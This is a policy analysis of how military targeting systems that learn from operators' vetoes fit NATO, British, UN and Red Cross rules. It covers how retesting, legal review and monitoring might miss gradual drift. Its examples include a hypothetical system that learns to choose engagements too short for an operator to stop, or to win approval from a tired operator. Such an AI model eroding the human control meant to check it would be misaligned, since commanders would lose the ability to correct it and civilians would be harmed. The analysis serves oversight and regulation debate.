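British approvals have their own weakness, which is that they can underrate the risk of a system that learns. Every use of AI gets a risk rating, and the most serious cases go to one of the ministry's top officials or, exceptionally, to ministers. This applies even when an operator approves each target. The rating should reflect residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards are working as intended. The vehicle system's main safeguard is the operator's veto. An assessor who assumes that the veto works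 will give the system a lower rating and may send it to a more junior official, even though learning could weaken the veto. The ministry requires a new assessment when material changes in outputs suggest a different level of risk, but this depends on somebody noticing the changes.

Managers of a project that cannot comply with the rules may also tailor the requirements if they assess and manage the added risk. The cover note describes the policy as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state". Part 2 has more detailed guidance on ethical risk but is not available to the general public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page from a tool that the ministry's research laboratory helped to create. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether Part 2 sets limits on online learning.

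The policy may also become outdated quickly. The ministry has committed to reviewing it at least every two years, so the November 2024 version was due for review last month. The UK government's letter *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), published in June, puts the doubling time of AI capabilities at four months. At that rate, capabilities would double six times between reviews two years apart, a 64-fold increase.

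JSP 936 shows that a member can have firm duties alongside general principles, including some for learning systems. But nearly all of its value for such systems comes from its detailed rules. A member that adopted only NATO's six principles would have no explicit rule requiring it to retest a system's earlier behaviour after an update, and could still say that it met the common baseline.

### Noticing, stopping and retesting

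Governability works only if someone notices the unintended behaviour. The principle requires AI to allow for detection, but it does not assign anybody to watch. Even an attentive supervisor may take a long time to notice a slow change. Suppose 1% of the vehicle system's proposals were plainly wrong in its trials, and learning has since doubled that rate. A supervisor who rechecks proposals at random would have to check about 800 to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At ten checks a day, that takes nearly three months, and the system may have changed again by then.

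The meaning of "unintended" is also unclear. Developers could argue that a system built to learn from its operators is performing its intended function, whatever it learns. They could make the same argument about the American directive's references to a weapon's design.

The off-switch must also still protect people as well as it did in the tests. Suppose a version of the vehicle system strikes unless the operator intervenes. Operators in the trials needed eight seconds to recognise a bus and stop the strike, but the system has since learned to choose engagements that last five. The switch still works, but operators can no longer use it in time. Real systems may not learn this behaviour, but testing the switch alone would not reveal it if they did. Switching a system off also does not undo what it has learned. It will restart with the same parameters and log unless someone restores an earlier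 version.

None of the six principles specifies when a changed system must be tested again. A member could test a weapon every week or every five years and, in either case, claim to test it across its entire life cycle. Defenders of the principles can fairly reply that more detailed rules should set such intervals, and that testing a fast-learning weapon every five years would plainly defeat the purpose of the reliability principle. But allies fighting alongside that member would have no agreed standard to cite if they objected.

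### The review board and its certification standard

NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board could supply such a measure. The alliance established it in October 2022 to turn the principles into practical tools, with one nominee from each member. Its key tasks include developing a certification standard for responsible AI. When work began in February 2023, NATO said the standard would translate the principles into "concrete checks and balances", notably on governability, traceability and reliability. The standard was due by the end of 2023.

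Almost three years after that deadline, no finished standard appears to be public. In *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*, a presentation from NATO headquarters, Nguyen (2024) listed technology outpacing the development of rules and standards as one of the main challenges. In November 2024, the UK Ministry of Defence said the board was still developing the standard. McDermid also treats it as unfinished in an article for the NATO Association of Canada that looks ahead to the 2026 intake of NATO's start-up accelerator. NATO's timeline records the start of the work but no completion. The board may, however, have produced a version for internal use.

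Even a finished standard might not solve the problem. NATO plans a "process standard", which would normally cover how people develop and manage AI rather than how well a particular system performs. That could still help, because a good process would include recording every update and deciding in advance how much change calls for a new test. But the plan also relies on project owners to assess periodically whether they are following the principles, and they will find drift only if they measure it. Once the board issues the standard, NATO's own bodies must comply with it, but members, which own nearly all of the weapons, may choose whether to use it. The board must also avoid raising "unnecessary barriers" to the rapid adoption of AI.

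NATO has made more visible progress on places to test. Its 2024 strategy called for an alliance-wide network for testing and evaluation, and acknowledged that NATO had not yet developed a baseline of best practice for testing and certifying AI. In March 2026, a NATO range in Latvia began its first test campaign for uncrewed systems. The alliance also wants members to bring new technology into their forces within 24 months, and plans a marketplace for "NATO-tested" counter-drone systems. If a system on that marketplace kept learning after the test, the label would apply only to the version tested.

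The Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), a NATO-linked military think tank, offers guidance in *The JAPCC AI Handbook* (Chochtoulas, Nayyar and colleagues, 2026). In its summary of the handbook, JAPCC lists testing, validation and certification among the challenges of military AI, "especially for adaptive systems", and recommends conservative assumptions where the stakes are high. The handbook is not NATO policy, and neither of the alliance's AI strategies contains a similar warning.

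## The view that weapons that learn need legal limits of their own

NATO leaves each member to decide how to handle a weapon that learns. Many governments, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and a coalition of campaign groups want international law to set limits for every army. The nearest thing to such a limit is a draft clause from the UN talks in Geneva about machine learning that changes a weapon's mission. The clause covers fewer weapons than it first appears to, and in November 2026 states again put off deciding whether any such rule would bind them.

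### The talks up to September 2026

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the UN's expert group on these weapons agreed eleven guiding principles in 2019, which the Convention's members then endorsed. The principles keep humans responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, require states to determine whether a new weapon would be lawful, and call for risk assessment during design, testing and deployment. Human responsibility covers a weapon's whole life cycle, so the principles do not depend on the weapon staying as it was when tested. But they don't mention learning or assign anyone a task when a weapon changes.

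From 2024 the group worked on a more detailed draft, which its Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, repeatedly revised. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists four versions between December 2025 and early September 2026. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

Some supporters of a treaty were disappointed. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. One of these dealt with making weapons that cannot comply with the law. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from 3 September,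 the chair removed it because some states rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing duties. Its removal matters for weapons that learn because engineers decide whether a weapon can update itself long before anyone uses it.

Even so, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) described the report as a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) found that more than 70 governments thought the same of the group's draft.

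### What the November conference decided

Support for international rules was also broad in New York. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted for this year's General Assembly resolution on the subject on 29 October. The Assembly's disarmament committee usually votes at that time of year, and the full Assembly votes in December. These resolutions show what most governments want but do not bind them.

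The Convention's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November, could have started negotiations on a binding protocol. A clear majority had backed negotiating one by 2028, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account in an advocacy group's newsletter. But the Convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. At about 2 a.m. on the last night, the draft text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by 3:30 a.m.

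States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports a target date of 2028 and no commitment to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could view it more pessimistically. For now, then, anything the expert group wrote about learning is a starting point for two more years of talks.

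### The clause on machine learning

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 included a rule that states should ensure a weapon could not "significantly" change its own mission parameters "without human intervention". The rule expressly covered changes made through machine learning in real time. Neither the American directive nor NATO's principles have a similar rule. It was still in the text on the day of adoption, as Türkiye's comment on paragraph 36(d) that afternoon shows.

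How much the rule achieves depends on what counts as a mission parameter. The draft does not define the term, but a neighbouring clause would have states limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. Suppose a commander sets the vehicle system to look for military vehicles on certain rural roads for six hours. If the software extended its own search to the next town, it would break the rule. If it learned from vetoes until it mistook buses for troop carriers, all the commander's settings would stay the same. The mission parameters are the commander's instructions, and the model's parameters, θ, determine how the software applies them, so learning can change what the system targets even when the instructions stay the same.

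The rule can also be read more broadly. Human Rights Watch (2026) described it as an assurance that "only a human can change the system's target and mission parameters", and urged states to keep it. If "target parameters" include what the software has learned to recognize as a military vehicle, an update that changes this breaks the rule. This reading would forbid most continual learning in targeting software, so states that want such software would presumably resist it.

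The word "significantly" is also a problem. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, records concern at a January consultation about the word and about systems that receive continuous updates. Suppose each of the operator's two hundred daily answers raises the share of civilian vehicles among the system's proposals by a thousandth of a percentage point. No single step would be significant or detectable in testing, but after ninety days the share would have risen by eighteen percentage points. On 3 September the chair told delegates that "material" now replaced terms such as "substantially" throughout the text, because those terms were ambiguous. But "material" also needs a measure and a baseline. Comparing the weapon with the version its lawyers approved would reveal the drift, but comparing it with the previous day's version would not.

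The phrase "without human intervention" is also a problem, because an operator's veto is a human intervention. If a system changes because its operator refused a strike, a government could argue that the operator intervened and the rule is satisfied. The drafters can't have meant that, since the operator was deciding about one vehicle and may not even know that the software learns. Human Rights Watch's paraphrase avoids the problem because it requires a person to make the change. The next draft could avoid it by requiring someone to knowingly approve each change.

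Türkiye gave a narrower interpretation of the rule hours before the group adopted the report. According to a United Nations transcript of that session, its delegate said the rule does not rule out autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a human has already authorised. That is reasonable for navigation, but a broader authorisation gives a weapon more room to learn within it. The December draft called for states to limit a weapon's targets, area and duration but set no figures.

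### Weapons whose operators approve every target

The UN text applies only to weapons that fit its description of LAWS. In the December version, a weapon fitted the description if it could find, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human operator" in those tasks. The operator of the vehicle system intervenes every time. If the system cannot strike without the operator's approval, it falls outside the description, and the clause on machine learning does not apply to it. The American exemption for semi-autonomous weapons leaves a similar gap.

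The final wording may cover more systems. On 4 September the chair recorded that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole description, and that neither a weapon's intended purpose nor its primary function matters. The American exemption, by contrast, depends on what a weapon is intended to do. Suppose the vehicle system had a second mode, switched off in normal use, in which it struck without waiting for an operator's answer. Under the chair's reading, it would count as a lethal autonomous weapon system even while an operator approved every strike.

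The chair also explained that a "specific group" of targets is one that the attackers have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a class of targets, and the weapon determines which objects belong to it, the weapon still falls within the description. This distinction works at launch but less well when a formation of tanks scatters before the drones arrive. The weapon must then identify which tanks were in the group, and software that learns may do this differently each time.

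The UN text covers weapons that fire unless someone stops them, including any that learn from being stopped. It mostly leaves out systems that learn from having their proposals refused, although people are likely to veto these systems far more often.

### The Red Cross and unpredictable weapons

In 2021 the ICRC, which has a special role in promoting the laws of war, called for a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used in such a way that their effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained. Its reasoning is that people who launch an attack must distinguish civilians from combatants, weigh the expected harm to civilians, and take precautions. All three duties require them to predict what a weapon will do, so someone who cannot predict this cannot lawfully decide to use it.

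The expert group's text includes a weaker version of this ban. The December draft prohibited the use of LAWS "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. The July draft retained this prohibition, and the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep it, along with a requirement that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

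Both versions concern effects, and a weapon can learn a great deal without becoming dangerous to civilians. Let H(θ) be the civilian harm to expect from an attack when the model has parameters θ, and let h be the most that a commander could lawfully accept for that attack. With a frozen model, testers have to show that

H(θ₀) ≤ h

where θ₀ is the version they tested. With a model that learns, they have to show that

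H(θ) ≤ h for every θ in R(t)

where R(t) is the set of all the versions the model could become after learning for a time t. This is much harder to show, but sometimes it is possible. If a weapon operates for one hour over an empty stretch of sea, its expected harm to civilians stays low whatever it learns. In a market town R(t) might contain only a handful of harmful versions, and the weapon could still fail.

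The draft's limits on duration, area and number of engagements make this proof easier, because a weapon that operates for less time has less chance to learn. But this holds only if the weapon returns to θ₀ after each mission. If it keeps what it has learned, a hundred one-hour missions may change it as much as a single hundred-hour mission.

States also disagree about how much predictability to require. In a United Nations transcript, one delegation argues that a weapon need only be "sufficiently or adequately predictable and explainable" to inform human judgment. It also asks the chair to restore the word "realistic" before "simulations". The chair had softened another requirement on 3 September, asking states to ensure that a weapon can be understood, because it is hard to guarantee that people do understand it. A learning weapon with good logs might meet that standard even if nobody had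 read the logs.

The ICRC asked for two further rules in August, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. To explain the second rule, it gave the example of a bus that soldiers use for a time and then give back, which may be civilian again by the time a weapon strikes. Both rules would reduce the damage that a badly trained system could do. Neither concerns learning, and a weapon limited to tanks would still depend on what it currently classifies as a tank.

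### China's "evolution" criterion

China's 2018 working paper for the expert group comes nearer to making learning itself the objection. It gives lethal autonomous weapons five basic characteristics, and a 2022 paper uses the same five to describe "unacceptable" ones:

- **Lethality:** a payload sufficient to kill.
- **Autonomy:** no human intervention or control during the entire task.
- **Impossibility of termination:** nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
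- **Indiscriminate effect:** the weapon kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- **Evolution:** the weapon learns by interacting with its environment and expands its functions and capabilities "in a way exceeding human expectations".

The last of these addresses a danger that most other proposals miss. If a weapon gains new abilities after its approval, it is no longer the weapon that reviewers assessed. A general duty to use weapons carefully gives a commander little help, because the commander doesn't know what to be careful about. It makes sense to treat a capacity for open-ended growth as a design fault.

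The list is not much use as a ban, though, because a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable. They have to apply together, since lethality alone would rule out nearly every weapon. The vehicle system is lethal, and with continual learning it might evolve. But its operator approves each strike and can switch it off, and it does not attack regardless of the target, so it lacks the other three characteristics. A drone that searches for targets on its own, out of radio contact, and updates its own model as it flies has lethality, autonomy and perhaps evolution, and nobody can stop it while contact is lost. It would still fall outside the list if it aimed only at what it identified as tanks. A timer that made it land after an hour would probably also remove the characteristic of being impossible to stop.

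A weapon with all five characteristics would be useless to most armies, which want to be able to recall their weapons and choose their targets. It would also be unlawful, since existing law forbids indiscriminate weapons. China could therefore support a ban on such weapons with almost no effect on its own forces. The paper says its list is not exhaustive, but adding characteristics would only narrow the category further.

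The wording of "evolution" is also narrow, because it covers only growth that exceeds human expectations. A system that adapts to vetoes by learning to crop pictures tightly has gained no new function. If its designers predicted the habit, it has not exceeded human expectations either, although the habit is just as bad for the people in the bus. China's recent statements are less specific. In September it supported developing rules for new technologies within the Convention and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone.

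### The campaign for meaningful human control

Stop Killer Robots, the main coalition of campaign groups, wants a treaty that guarantees "meaningful human control", a phrase the British group Article 36 popularised in 2013. Article 36 says such control requires predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user, a chance for timely human action, and accountability afterwards. A system that learns from vetoes could undermine all four by becoming less predictable, showing the operator less, leaving less time to refuse, and making it harder to work out afterwards why a strike happened.

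Campaigners' most persuasive argument is about accountability. Stop Killer Robots told the expert group in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge. If the vehicle system learned over a season to report buses as troop carriers, its engineers could say that they had tested a different version, the commander that the lawyers had approved it, and the operator that the picture showed a troop carrier. All three might be telling the truth, in which case perhaps no individual would be responsible for an unlawful strike, although the state still would be.

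Campaigners also want firmer wording. In *Box IV* (2026), Stop Killer Robots asked for the draft's measures on legal review and testing to become binding duties. Human Rights Watch recommended linking the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Campaigners seem to have lost that point, because Türkiye's statement on the last day refers to "control and human judgment". The word order matters for learning systems because, if control need not be human, a government could count software that watches other software as control.

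The weakness of "meaningful human control" is that it doesn't specify how much a weapon's behaviour can change before control becomes meaningless. A treaty could set that limit in an annex or leave it to later meetings, but if each government set its own, the outcome would look much like NATO's baseline.

### The case that existing law is enough

Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for more restrictions. It called human control important for compliance but would let each state choose the form that control takes. The United States has long argued that existing law is adequate. In a 2018 paper on the humanitarian benefits of these technologies, it added that autonomy can protect civilians, for instance through munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves. Türkiye opposes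 a binding instrument and does not accept that "control and human judgment" requires constant, direct control of a weapon.

Existing law already covers much of this problem. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, classes an attack as indiscriminate if its effects cannot be limited as the law requires. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets, and must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. These duties apply regardless of how the weapon works or when its software last changed. A commander who learns in July that the vehicle system has started to propose buses as targets cannot lawfully rely on test results from March.

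A ban on learning is not obviously safer either. A frozen model also becomes unreliable when its surroundings change. A system that learned within a day that a certain minibus carries schoolchildren might save lives that a frozen one would endanger until its next update. Rules written for current methods could also fail to cover later ones. If a treaty banned changes to a model's parameters during use, designers could comply with its wording and still let the system learn by storing what it learned in a separate memory.

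These are good arguments against a crude ban, but weaker arguments that the present law is sufficient, because attackers' duties depend on what they know or could feasibly find out. A commander who does not know that the weapon has changed may break no rule by using it. Existing law does not clearly require anyone to build the weapon so that the change is visible, or to check for it. Legal review is supposed to fill some of that gap.

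### What a legal review covers

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether it would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The United States and Türkiye have not joined the Protocol, although the United States reviews weapons under its own policy. Türkiye stated for the record that each state will carry out the reviews in the new UN text according to its own obligations.

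Suppose a ministry's lawyers review the vehicle system in March with continual learning switched on. In its trials, one in a thousand proposed targets was a civilian bus, and operators caught nearly all of these. The lawyers approve the system. By July, after months of operator vetoes, one in fifty proposed targets is a civilian bus.

In March the lawyers may have approved only θ₀, the version they saw in the trials, in which case the July system is a different one that nobody has reviewed. Or they may have approved the learning system as a whole, including everything it might become, with evidence about only one version. A careful reviewer would avoid both positions by writing limits into the approval, for example that it holds only while buses make up fewer than one proposal in five hundred. With that limit, the approval would lapse during the season.

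Without such a limit, it is unclear whether July's system counts as new, because Article 36 does not define the word. The ICRC's 2006 guide to legal reviews covers weapons that a state modifies after they have passed a review, and existing weapons whose function a modification alters. The UN draft of December 2025 goes further and calls for a review of modifications with "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. This is a better test than a change of "design", because it concerns what the weapon does. The draft also doesn't specify that a person must have made the modification, so the twentyfold rise in buses ought to trigger a review even though no engineer has altered the system.

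| Change since the March review | Is it a modification under the December draft? |
|---|---|
| Engineers release a retrained model | Yes, if it significantly affects targeting |
| The system updates θ after each answer | Arguably, once the combined effect is significant |
| The system's log of vetoes grows | Arguably, if the log counts as part of the weapon |
| Civilians begin to drive a former army model | No, although the earlier findings may no longer hold |

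Somebody also has to notice that the weapon has changed, and this is where the law helps least. The reviewing lawyers work in a ministry and see the weapon before it enters service. The operator sees one proposal at a time and cannot easily compare July with March. The manufacturer may have the logs but owes no duty under Article 36, which binds states. A commander hears about strikes that went wrong but seldom about buses that an operator refused to hit. The December draft asked states to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations, but that process would start only after people had been harmed. A state could therefore honestly report that it reviews every significant modification, yet never review this one because nobody had noticed it.

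### Proposals for repeated review

Several legal scholars would replace the single review with a series. In *The Utility of Weapons Reviews in Addressing Concerns Raised by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023), Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders treat review as a process that should begin with a weapon's design and continue throughout its service. Lawyers who are involved early can ask for a learning system that engineers can freeze, or one that keeps the records a later review will need. In *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2021), Tobias Vestner and Altea Rossi extend the idea to military algorithms that are not themselves weapons. Such reviews would cover targeting software that an army buys separately from its drones, as well as systems whose operators approve every target.

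The usual reply is about cost. In a 2017 study of Article 36 for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen write that reviewing complex technology requires expensive tests and technical skills that many states lack. Only a minority of states are known to have a regular review procedure.

Whether repeated review is practical depends mostly on how the weapon learns. An army might have forty vehicle systems, each learning from its own crew. If each system updates after each of its crew's 200 daily answers, and every update needs a review, lawyers would face 8,000 reviews a day. Reviewing each system monthly would mean 480 reviews a year. At three working days each, these would occupy six or seven people full-time, which a large defence ministry could manage for an important weapon. At three weeks each, they would occupy more than thirty. If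 the army collected the vetoes centrally and released one retrained model to all forty systems each quarter, it would need four reviews a year.

By this arithmetic, retraining is preferable to continual learning, and a state could limit itself to retraining without a treaty by refusing to approve weapons that update themselves in use. Those who want faster adaptation can reply that three months is a long time in a war where the enemy changes its equipment every few weeks. Lawyers could keep up by reviewing a system's limits instead of each version, with automatic measurements to alert them when the system goes outside those limits. But their review would then depend on the quality of the measurements, and therefore on whoever designs the tests.

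### Learning itself, or only its unpredictability

A rule about unpredictability and a rule about learning should cover different weapons. The first should cover a weapon that has stopped learning but whose effects are hard to foresee because it reacts oddly to scenes outside its training. The rule about learning should apply to a weapon that keeps learning, even within limits tight enough to keep its effects foreseeable.

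| Proposal | Frozen but unpredictable | Learning but predictable |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 guiding principles | General duties only | General duties only |
| ICRC's ban on unpredictable weapons | Prohibited | Allowed |
| UN clause on mission parameters | Not affected | Restricted if learning changes the mission |
| China's five characteristics | Not caught | Not caught |
| Treaty on meaningful human control | Probably prohibited | Depends on the treaty's wording |
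| Existing law without additions | Unlawful to use if its effects cannot be limited | Allowed |
| Repeated legal review | Likely to fail its first review | Reviewed again when its targeting changes |

Only the UN clause and repeated review address learning itself. China's criterion includes learning but sets so many other conditions that it would rarely apply. The ICRC's ban covers learning only when it makes a weapon's effects unpredictable. Those cases are the most likely to kill civilians, so the ban may be the more valuable rule even though it is less specific. It would do little about a system that predictably learns to get a tired operator to approve bad proposals.

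There are even fewer options for the vehicle system, whose operator approves each strike. The UN clause and the ICRC's ban apply only to autonomous weapons, so existing law and repeated review are all that remain. States have until 2028 to change that, and could do so by applying the clause on mission parameters to any weapon whose targeting software changes in use, whether or not an operator approves each strike.

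## Whether weapons in use learn from their operators

Public accounts of Ukrainian, Russian and American targeting software describe models that engineers train, release and later replace. None shows a fielded weapon learning directly from its operators' vetoes. But engineers can retrain some of the models within days, and the Pentagon's Project Maven was already turning operators' corrections into training data in 2018.

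### The case for dealing with present faults first

Sceptics hold that armies field models that do not learn during use, that people make and test the updates, and that a weapon that learns from its operators' vetoes is hypothetical. Samuel Bendett of the Center for a New American Security said in The Christian Science Monitor in November 2024 that both sides in Ukraine were using AI on a small scale, in "relatively simple" systems often based on commercial technology. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from June 2025, describes drones that carry out tasks they were trained for and cannot adapt until people fine-tune them.

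Kateryna Bondar reached a similar view after dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers. In CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), Bondar wrote that autonomy in the American military's sense was not yet present on the battlefield. In this year's CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande still found that nobody had fielded a drone that could carry out a whole mission by itself.

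These are judgements about technology, and the conclusion about rules also assumes that testers and lawyers have limited time and should spend it on the many faults that already put people at risk. The Institute for the Study of War describes combat footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locks onto an armoured vehicle, then turns away at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. Nothing suggests that learning in service contributed to the failure. If the Pentagon's chief tester does lose two-thirds of the office's funding, a sceptic could reasonably want the remaining staff to work on failures like this one.

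The hardware also gives reason to doubt that these weapons learn in use. Many Ukrainian drones carry a module smaller than a bar of soap, with a cheap chip that runs a small model. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one. A one-way attack drone also destroys itself, so anything it learned in flight would be lost unless the drone could send it back through enemy jamming.

Such drones give their operators little to veto. With the VGI-9, which manufacturers described to CSIS as one of the most widely used targeting systems, the pilot finds the target on the video feed and locks onto it, so the software makes no proposal that the pilot could refuse. After the lock, the onboard software flies the drone the rest of the way.

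People veto targets mainly when software proposes targets to them. That software often runs on servers, where it has more computing power than it would on a drone and isn't destroyed in the strike. The sceptics' best technical arguments are about the drone and apply much less to this software.

### What is known about updates

| Systems | Data for updates | Time between updates | Who approves an update |
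|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian target recognition | Combat footage that people have labelled | "Frequent", with no interval given | Not stated |
| Russian attack drones | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Maven | Analysts' corrections in 2018; current practice not stated | About a day in 2018; current interval not stated | Not stated, though an intelligence agency has charge of testing |
| Language models for US planning | Mostly the developers' own training data | New models due within 30 days of public release | The Pentagon's AI office sets the schedule; final approval not stated |

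### Ukrainian and Russian drones

Ukraine trains its models on Avengers Labs, a platform that holds 5 million labelled battlefield frames, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. Most of the frames come from Delta, the country's battlefield-management software, and the ministry keeps adding more. A detection system trained on them processes over 100,000 drone video streams a month. The ministry claims the system finds 70% of enemy targets in those streams but gives no figure for false detections. That figure would reveal more about how often operators have to reject a detection.

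To produce an update, people label new footage to a common standard, and engineers use some of it to train a small model for a particular camera or type of drone. The ministry's team then checks the model against images kept out of the training data, such as one of a tank hidden in bushes or under an anti-drone net. Of these steps, only sending out the new version is quick.

The clearest public evidence of how long retraining takes comes from Zvook, a network of microphones that detects drones and missiles. According to CSIS, the team needs about a week to record enough of a new drone type's sound for training, and then updates every station remotely. Zvook is only a sensor, but retraining a targeting model would involve much the same work. Developers quoted in Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* say that cleaning and labelling data is the slow and expensive part.

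That cost gives engineers a reason to use vetoes, because an operator's answer provides a label at no extra cost. Operators do give such answers. Yurii Myronenko, the defence ministry's inspector general, says in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* that the AI detects a target and recommends engagement, and the operator decides. The vehicle system works the same way. Myronenko also says that developers submit their training code to a secure platform and cannot copy the data, but he does not say whether the data include operators' refusals.

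The 2025 CSIS study says machine learning allows a system to "learn from each operation" and refine its responses, but this is poor evidence that any drone updates its own model. The passage describes what such techniques can do in general, and the next paragraph says their use on Ukrainian battlefields is limited to basic recognition and tracking.

According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*, Ukrainian units were using more than 70 AI systems to strike targets by September 2026, and a human made the final decision on each target. The ministry's account of Avengers Labs also describes drones that enter an area, find a target and act "in accordance with the mission logic". It is unclear whether an operator approves those targets.

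Less is known about Russian drones. Russian experts claim that the Tyuvik navigates with preloaded maps and image recognition, both of which can work with a frozen model. Bondar and Mande call another drone, the V2U, the closest anyone has come to full autonomy, and warn that Russia is learning from every engagement. Their warning concerns learning by Russia's engineers and commanders. Even if the V2U did update its own model, a drone that flies without a link to an operator would receive no vetoes to learn from.

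### Maven and the "train AI" button

The closest public precedent for a system that adapts to its operators' vetoes is the US military's Project Maven, which began as software that picked out people and vehicles in drone video. In C4ISRNET's *What the Pentagon is learning from its massive machine learning project* (2018), the project's deputy chief, Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, described a button on the analyst's screen labelled "train AI". An analyst could press it when the software mistook a palm tree for a person, for example. The system then saved the frames before and after that moment and sent them out of the theatre. People relabelled them, the developer retrained the model, and the new version went back to the field. Floyd said this took about a day or less. At Africa Command, staff retrained the model six times in five days.

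Maven's parameters stayed fixed between releases, so this was retraining rather than continual learning. At the time, Maven analysed intelligence and did not control weapons. But users' corrections changed its behaviour within about a day, which shows that this kind of adaptation needs no technical breakthrough.

Maven has since become central to American targeting. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the military, took over the part that deals with images. MeriTalk reported in 2024 that the NGA is responsible for the labelled data, the algorithms and the testing. The same agency therefore improves the models and checks them. It drew on the war in Ukraine to improve the algorithms, for example on destroyed equipment, according to C4ISRNET's *Geospatial-intelligence agency making strides on Project Maven AI*.

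The wider Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines these detections with other intelligence to speed up targeting. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said it had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the Iran campaign, or about 340 a day. He added that the department sends out algorithms and operational units then rework the targeting process around them. It is unclear whether a button like Floyd's is still part of the system.

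Operators could produce very many vetoes. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of NGA, said Army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour with Maven, "choosing and dismissing targets" (Breaking Defense, 2025). At that rate, a unit would produce 200 answers, the vehicle system's daily total, in twelve minutes.

### Language models used in planning

The Department of War's AI strategy, issued in January 2026, included Agent Network, a project to develop AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (Department of War, 2026). The kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it. A separate project, GenAI.mil, offers commercial models to the department's three million staff. The strategy calls for new models to reach users within 30 days of their public release.

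The companies that build these models train them for millions of customers, so a new release may treat a targeting question differently for reasons unrelated to the operators. Operators' decisions could still reach a company's training data through their prompts. A Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September partly addresses this. According to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026), officials want contracts to guarantee that the department's data and prompts do not train outside models. But that provision concerns tools for writing software, and it leaves the department free to train its own models.

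The strategy also leaves open whether planning tools keep a memory of earlier sessions.

### How operators' decisions change a frozen model's behaviour

Operators' decisions can shape the next version of a weapon if engineers add them to its training data, but they cover only the vehicles that the old version proposed. Suppose the vehicle system detects 10,000 vehicles in five days and proposes 1,000 of them, of which the operator approves 800 and vetoes 200. The next model then learns from 1,000 labelled vehicles. The other 9,000 stay unlabelled, so it gets no correction for any troop carriers that the old version missed. If 16 of the approved vehicles were really civilian, the next model learns to treat vehicles like them as military.

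The relabelling in Project Maven offers some protection against this. A second person who looks at the frames may notice that a supposed troop carrier is a bus. But if the operator refused to strike a real troop carrier because of a clinic outside the frame, the second person cannot tell that from the image. The "train AI" button avoided this problem because analysts pressed it only to report a misidentification. An army that trained a system on every refusal would mix mistakes about what a vehicle is with decisions about whether to strike it.

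**Through stored memory or context.** A language model that receives a log of past refusals with each task can change its next answer while its parameters stay fixed. This route is faster than the other and harder to see, because nobody has to relabel data or release a new version.

Memory also complicates the 30-day target for new models. Suppose a planning tool has logged six months of decisions under one model, and the department replaces that model. Testers may have tried the new model with an empty log and the old model with the full one, but not the new model with the full log, which is what the unit will use. The new model might treat refusals in the log as a firm rule where the old one treated them as a mild preference.

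### Whether fast retraining closes the gap

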